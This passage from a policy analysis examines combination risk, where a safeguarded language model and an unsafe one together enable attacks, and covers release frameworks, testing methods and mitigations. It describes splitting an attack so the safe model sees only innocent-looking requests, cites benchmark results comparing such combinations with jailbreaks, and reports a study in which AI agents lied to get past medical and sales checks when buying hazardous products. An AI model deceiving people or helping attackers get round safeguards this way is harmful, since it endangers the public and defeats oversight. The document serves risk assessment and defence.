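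Now suppose that another company releases an equivalent safe model. The chance of an attack is still 10%, but removing either safe model alone would no longer lower it. Neither safe model uniquely enables the attack, though the unsafe one still does. The first safe model is as useful to attackers as before, but it has dropped below the critical threshold because a competitor released an equivalent.

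Meta reasoned that if its model did not uniquely enable an essential part of a scenario, that part would remain a barrier to catastrophe. This is correct if no model can do that part, but if a competitor's model can do it just as well, the barrier is already gone.

The framework also covered only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could achieve at the same scale and cost with existing tools. Once both models were public, attackers might achieve the outcome with existing tools. Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, so it could stop testing for this one just when it had become possible.

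Under the framework, Meta would also not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a dangerous scenario, even if the model did not enable the whole scenario. A safe model would pass this test if the testers tried it alone, but it could fail if they paired it with an unsafe one. If an equivalent safe model were already available, the testers might find that the new one gave attackers no extra help.

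Meta no longer uses that wording. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a revised framework for both open and closed models on April 8, 2026. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario. If it would, Meta will deploy the model only after putting safeguards in place and validating them.

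The new wording works better for substitutes. A model can contribute substantially to an attack even if the attacker could have used another one, just as a supplier contributes to a building even if other suppliers were available. The wording also fits complements, because the safe model accounts for eight of the ten percentage points in the example.

The rule still leaves open whether testers should assume that the attacker also has an unsafe model. If they don't, the safe model counts as contributing nothing. If they do, Meta would need safeguards that reduce how much the safe model helps the unsafe one. Refusals would not achieve this, because the safe model receives only innocent-looking requests. For an open-weight model, the only reliable safeguard might be not to release it.

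### Matching a rival's weaker safeguards

The clauses that let a developer match a rival's weaker safeguards assume that doing so adds little risk. That assumption holds when the two models are perfect substitutes, but it can be badly wrong when they are complements.

In another invented example, two companies have equally capable models. The chance of an attack is 1% if both have strong safeguards and 2% if either weakens its own. The table shows how much one company would add to that chance by weakening its safeguards, depending on whether its rival has already done so.

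| Rival's safeguards | Total if the company stays strict | Total if it weakens its safeguards | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Weak, and the models are substitutes | 2% | 2% | None |
| Weak, and the models are complements | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

If the models are complements, the company's own safeguards matter most when its rival's are weak, so a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards in response would weaken them just when they are most needed.

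Anthropic's former policy assumed that the increase would be small. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully would prevent the mistake if OpenAI tested the two models together. Its promise to remain more protective than the rival would not prevent it, because a model can have better safeguards than the rival's model and still provide the one thing that model lacks.

### What the rules require people to know

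A developer learns nothing about the 10% figure from testing a model on its own, yet that figure decides the outcome under three of the four rules. If the true figure were 4%, a safe model released second would add exactly two percentage points and pass the existing-models rule, but at 5% it would fail. Researchers are unlikely to measure the chance of a rare attack that precisely.

The number of combinations makes this harder. Twenty models form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. A developer does not have to test them all, since most models will add nothing to one another, but it has to know which combinations to test. Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for advanced systems whose capabilities depend on the tools and other systems connected to them.

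The clean-baseline rule also requires judging every earlier release. An allocator under a joint limit needs to know the total risk and compare the benefits of very different models. Neither rule would be practical for a company acting alone, though it could at least try to apply the existing-models rule.

Developers would also have to agree on a rule. If the unsafe model came first and the safe model's developer used the stand-alone rule, the total would reach 10%, even if every other developer carefully counted the models already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and suggests that more uniform practices might help.

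### The cost of withholding a safe model

All four rules apply the same two-point limit however useful a model is. Under the existing-models rule, this can lead to an outcome that is worse for both risk and usefulness. If the unsafe model comes first, the chance of an attack is 2% and the public loses the safe model. If the safe model comes first, the chance is 1% and the public keeps what is probably the more valuable model.

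Jones and colleagues argue that release decisions should weigh a capability's benefits against its risks as a whole. A model's skill at explaining things might help a weaker model do harm, but it could also help people repair faulty software and spot malicious behaviour. A limit on added risk would be easier to defend if developers could exceed it when the benefits were exceptional, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate those benefits.

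Some benefits reduce the risk itself. If defenders used the safe model to find software flaws and respond to attacks, the chance of an attack might fall below 1% with the safe model alone and below 10% with both models. A rule that counted only the help the safe model gave attackers would overstate the added risk.

Attackers can also combine closed models with unsafe ones, so keeping the weights private would not necessarily solve the problem. The public would lose the benefits of open weights while much of the added risk remained. Developers therefore need to compare at least three options: releasing the weights, offering the model only as a service, and withholding it.

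### Can reassessment remove the dependence on order?

If both models in the example were closed, the continual reassessment that Jones and colleagues call for could make release order largely unimportant. If the safe model came first and the unsafe one followed, either developer could still restrict or withdraw its model, so whoever decided between them could choose the better outcome.

Reassessment works less well if only one model is closed. When the unsafe model has open weights, only the safe model's developer can act. It would have to withdraw its model even if it released first and its rival broke the rules. Because this burden would fall on developers that keep control of their models, they might publish their weights to avoid it, which would make the problem worse.

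If both models have open weights, reassessment can reveal that the total has risen to 10% but cannot directly lower it. Tse and colleagues accept this limit. If an open-weight model is found after release to belong in the highest risk category, they recommend responding through the wider network of companies and users. For instance, hosts might stop distributing the model while defenders prepare for the attack. These measures could reduce the harm, but the developer could no longer choose to withhold the model.

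Existing plans for reassessment also tend to focus on changes to a developer's own model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after changes to the model's training data, design, tools or method of release. They separately call for periodic reviews of whether overall growth in capabilities requires a different threshold. Meta's current framework is broader in one respect, because Meta promises to update its published assessment whenever circumstances materially change its view of the risk. A new dangerous partner model could count, though the framework's examples are a major incident and an expansion of a model's capabilities or access.

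A staged release gives a developer some time to reassess the risk before the weights become public. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 went first to selected security partners, then to a wider group through an online service, and only later became available to download. Z.ai, which made the model, helped write their framework, so the account is not independent. Staging doesn't help if an unsafe model that could be used with the released one appears after the weights are published.

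Developers of open-weight models could instead count likely partners in advance. Suppose the safe model comes first and there is a 25% chance that the unsafe one will appear later, whatever the safe model's developer does. The safe model's expected contribution is then 25% of eight points, or exactly two, so it just passes. If the chance is higher than 25%, the safe model fails.

The same method would apply to an unsafe model released first. It adds one point alone and nine if a suitable safe model follows, so its expected addition would exceed the limit if the chance of such a model following were greater than 12.5%. This would make it harder to release a weak unsafe model first and thereby block a better one.

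Estimating likely partners makes the rule depend less on release order but does not remove the dependence, because the second developer still knows more than the first. It also replaces a measurement with a forecast. With so many altered open-weight models already available, a safe model may often be almost certain to have an unsafe partner. A strict limit would then block many useful models, unless developers could show that the available partners gain little from them.

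## How can developers and regulators test for combination risk?

A rule or standard of care that accounts for partner models is useful only if someone can measure what the models do together. Testers can adapt their existing methods for single models, but they also have to decide which partners to include and what to compare each pair with.

### Naming the harm and the attacker

An assessment should start with a specific harm, because two models may be complements for one task and substitutes for another. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category, but testers can list the steps in breaking into a company's network and locking its files, then score each one.

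Testers also need to specify what kind of attacker they are assuming. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave this vague, and proposes that they define six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. It compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial, which make it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

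Which pairs of models are realistic depends on the attacker. An amateur with a laptop can't run the largest open-weight models or retrain them. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. When testers simulate an amateur, they should therefore pair the safe model with the best unsafe model he could find, even if he couldn't have made it himself.

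### Choosing partner models

Testing every pair quickly comes to require a large number of outputs. For the flawed-code task, Jones and colleagues combined each of three capable models with each of five weaker ones. These 15 pairs, tested on 300 examples each, produced 4,500 of the experiment's 12,000 outputs. Two controls for each of the eight models produced another 4,800, and the rest came from combining the Claude models with themselves and each other.

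Including another capable model would have added five pairs, another weaker model three, and both together nine. If the number of models on each side doubles, the number of pairs quadruples, and testers have to check each pair for every harm and type of attacker. Some tasks are also slow to run. The tweet task needed such long prompts that testing one capable model took days, so the researchers tried only one pair.

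Detecting a small effect takes far more attempts than detecting a large one. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect), fewer than 20 attempts per group would be enough to detect a rise in success from 3% to 43%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 per group.

Testers can save money by first scoring each model on each step of the task, which takes only eight sets of scores for eight models. They should then fully test a pair if one model does well at a step where the other fails. If several models have similar scores, testers can use one to represent the group. A weaker model may be unable to use the help it gets, so testers should also try a few pairs at random to see what this screening misses.

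Testers need to choose the weaker partner carefully. Claude 3 Opus achieved little with Llama 2 13B but a great deal with Llama 2 70B, so a developer that tested only the smaller Llama would have badly underestimated the risk. Sensible partners for a safe model would include the most capable model that complies with harmful requests, a popular uncensored model that runs on ordinary hardware, and any model with a relevant tool or specialised skill that the safe model lacks.

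A company with a stronger closed model could remove that model's refusals and use it as a stand-in for open-weight partners that don't exist yet. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about half a year, so this test would give a rough idea of the partners that attackers might soon have.

### Making a fair comparison

To measure how much a strong model with safeguards adds to a weak one without them, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, defined "misuse uplift" on a set of tasks T as

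Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here r_attack is the share of tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly.

Many existing tests cannot measure combination risk. Some are so easy that the weak model passes them alone. Others contain questions so harmless that the strong model has no reason to refuse. Two versions of Claude, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one widely used set. Brown and colleagues therefore kept only tasks that the weak models failed, strong models with safeguards refused, and strong models without them could answer. They started with 4,800 candidate questions and ended with 50 in biology, plus some in cybersecurity.

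They also allowed each attack method twelve requests to the strong model per question. This helps address a doubt about the earlier experiments, which had tried only mild jailbreaks. When the strong model was GPT-5, a simple way of combining models scored 45.3%, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best jailbreak scored higher, at 67.3% compared with 52.8%. Because a pair is not always an attacker's best option, testers should compare it with the strongest single-model attack that the same attacker could carry out.

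The results do not show how often combinations help with harmful tasks in general, because the researchers removed every question that the weak models could usually answer. They also treated an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, without having experts check it.

Uplift also differs from combination risk. GPT-4o answered 42.0% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so part of its uplift came from what it would do without a partner. To isolate the effect of combining two models, testers need success rates for all four worlds:

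combination effect = r_both − r_safe − r_unsafe + r_neither.

The last term matters most in trials with people, who can do some of the work themselves. Testers could randomly assign volunteers with similar skills to the four groups and give each group the same time, training and money. Otherwise, the pair might look better only because its users tried harder. Testers could replace the most dangerous steps with harmless tasks that need the same skills.

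### Turning success rates into risk

A higher success rate matters more if many people are likely to attempt an attack or if each success does a lot of damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI, using past incidents and expert review. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

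These estimates assume one model, but the method could cover two. It breaks an attack into steps and, when an attacker has to complete all of them, multiplies the steps' chances of success. Suppose an attack has one hard but innocent-looking step and one easy but malicious step. The safe model helps with the first and the unsafe model with the second. The invented figures below show the result, assuming 20 attempts a year and $1 million in losses from each success.

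| World | Hard step succeeds | Malicious step succeeds | Whole attack succeeds | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 10% | 20% | 2% | $0.4 million |
| Safe model only | 50% | 20% | 10% | $2.0 million |
| Unsafe model only | 10% | 80% | 8% | $1.6 million |
| Both models | 50% | 80% | 40% | $8.0 million |

The two models together add $7.6 million. The safe model alone would add $1.6 million and the unsafe one $1.2 million, so the remaining $4.8 million comes from the combination. The amount attributed to the safe model also depends on the baseline, since it adds $1.6 million to a world without AI but $6.4 million to one that already has the unsafe model.

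The method handles substitutes differently, because an attacker with several routes to the same goal needs only one to work. If two models each offer a separate route with a 50% chance of success, an attacker with both has a 75% chance, provided the routes fail independently. The second model adds less if both tend to fail for the same reasons.

Multiplying the steps assumes that the unsafe model can use what the safe one produces. If testers have measured the pair's success rate on the whole task, they should use that instead. The method could also underestimate the effect of a strong pair, because it leaves out any additional attackers attracted by a better chance of success.

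Time is another obstacle, because one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For each factor, they consider about five levels of AI capability, so a factor that depends on two AI models could require 25 combinations. Murray and colleagues have tried using language models in place of some experts.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven. In the one case that human experts assessed together, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. Testers could still use such a model to help find the step where a partner model adds most, but they could not use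 it to judge reliably whether a release stays within a limit of two percentage points.

### When to repeat the test

Every new release creates new combinations, but repeating the whole assessment each time would be too expensive, so testers could decide beforehand what would trigger another one. They could reassess when a new model succeeds at a step where all the earlier partners failed, when a new tool lets models do more, or when there is evidence that attackers are using a particular pair. Scheduled reassessments, perhaps every six months, would catch gradual changes that don't set off any of these triggers.

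A test that finds little added risk gives only limited reassurance, because a different partner model or a more skilled user might have produced a more harmful result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testers should therefore report which partner models, attackers and methods they tried, and treat the result as out of date once those no longer represent what people can use.

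### What current practice includes

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 does not include a test with a second developer's model. It comes closest in its list of ways that someone might alter a model after release, which includes merging (joining the weights of several models into one) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Both produce a single new model, but an attacker can pass work between two models without changing either.

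The framework could include pair tests with little change. It sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspended release. A model belongs in the green zone only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and any versions people might make from it. Developers could apply the same condition to the original model when it is used with other models that people are likely to combine with it.

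OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss did not pair it with another model either. The benchmark by Brown and colleagues shows that testers can automate at least part of combination testing, so a lack of methods does not fully explain why these tests are missing.

### Who should do the testing?

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an organisation take on a risk-management task if it has enough information and capability to do something useful, or if it has much more of both than others in the supply chain. When the risk comes from a combination of models, no single organisation has the most information and capability for every part of the job.

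A developer can test its model before anyone else has it, remove the refusals to see what the model could do, and download other open-weight models to test with it. But it usually can't see what its rivals are about to release, and it has commercial and legal reasons not to search thoroughly for risks. The unsafe model may come from a volunteer or a small company that can't afford the tests. Özcan and colleagues add that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

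A shared evaluator could test each important pair of models once, which would save every developer from repeating the work. Companies might share unreleased models with it in confidence, so it could find a dangerous pair before either model came out. But if companies paid for the evaluator and chose what to submit, it would depend on the firms whose releases it might delay. Developers outside the scheme could also release models it had never tested.

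A government institute is less dependent on the companies and may know more about real attackers. The British and American institutes have tested an open-weight model together, so governments can cooperate. But an institute needs access to closed models before release, and it may have no power to demand this from a foreign developer. It may also face political pressure to approve domestic companies' models. Publishing detailed results could help attackers choose which models to combine, but other researchers can't check results that are kept secret.

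Hosts such as Hugging Face know which altered models people download most, so they can help testers choose which ones to pair with a new model. A host that also runs models may see the same customer using both models in a pair. But a host may first learn of a new model when someone uploads it, and it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. Thorough testing would also add to a host's costs and might drive uploaders to a less careful competitor.

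It is probably best to divide the testing between developers and a shared evaluator or government institute. That body could maintain a standard set of partner models, using data from hosts on which models people use. Each developer would test its own model against that set before release, and the shared body would repeat some of those tests and assess new combinations later. Developers would then have less freedom to choose weak partners, and careful developers would not have to track every other model. Regulators would still need the power to require tests from developers who refused to take part.

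### Responses other than withholding the model

If a test finds a dangerous pair, the developer has options besides withholding the model, though some work only while the developer or a host controls access.

| Response | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|
| Staged release | No, but defences prepared during the early stages remain useful |
| Vetted access to sensitive abilities | Only if the public weights lack those abilities |
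| Monitoring accounts across many requests | Only for people who use a hosted copy |
| Information sharing between developers | Yes, as a warning to hosts, defenders and other developers |
| Screening dangerous purchases | Yes, if the attack requires such a purchase |

During a staged release, outside testers can test the model together with other models it is likely to be combined with, while its developer can still delay the next stage. Staging is most useful if the developer decides in advance which results would stop the release, because otherwise it only postpones the decision about whether to release the model.

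Vetted access lets approved researchers use a sensitive ability that the public version lacks. With a closed model, the company can check users and grant the ability through its own service. Vetted access is harder with open weights, because the published files must not contain the ability. Tse and colleagues describe research on training models with selected capabilities in separate modules, which a developer can leave out of the release. Researchers have so far demonstrated this only in small models. Like data filtering, the method suits specialised knowledge better than general programming skill.

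Brown and colleagues recommend monitoring a customer's requests over time instead of judging each one separately. An attacker can try to avoid this monitoring by changing accounts, and can avoid it completely by running an open-weight model privately. Companies that monitor their own closed models can still learn how attackers divide their work. Tse and colleagues suggest using this evidence to infer how people may be misusing comparable open-weight models.

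Developers could share those findings and the results of pair tests. A warning might lead another company to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, and give defenders time to prepare. Companies may hesitate to reveal weaknesses to competitors, so a trusted intermediary could pass on the warning without naming the customer or publishing the method. Hosts could also take down an especially dangerous partner model. But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when people upload altered versions, and removing a download doesn't affect existing copies.

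Protection outside the models doesn't depend on which models, if any, the attacker used. A DNA supplier that checks orders can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing how the customer designed it, even if two models each provided only innocent-looking help. Such checks work only for attacks that need a controlled material or service. An attacker can copy malicious software without buying anything, so defenders have to rely on measures such as fixing flaws quickly and limiting what an intruder can reach.

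AI may also weaken checks on purchases. In case studies of AI agents that operate phones, *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that commercial models could get past medical and sales checks when asked to buy hazardous combinations of products. Sellers of the most dangerous materials would therefore need evidence beyond the buyer's own statements to verify the buyer's identity and the order's legitimacy.
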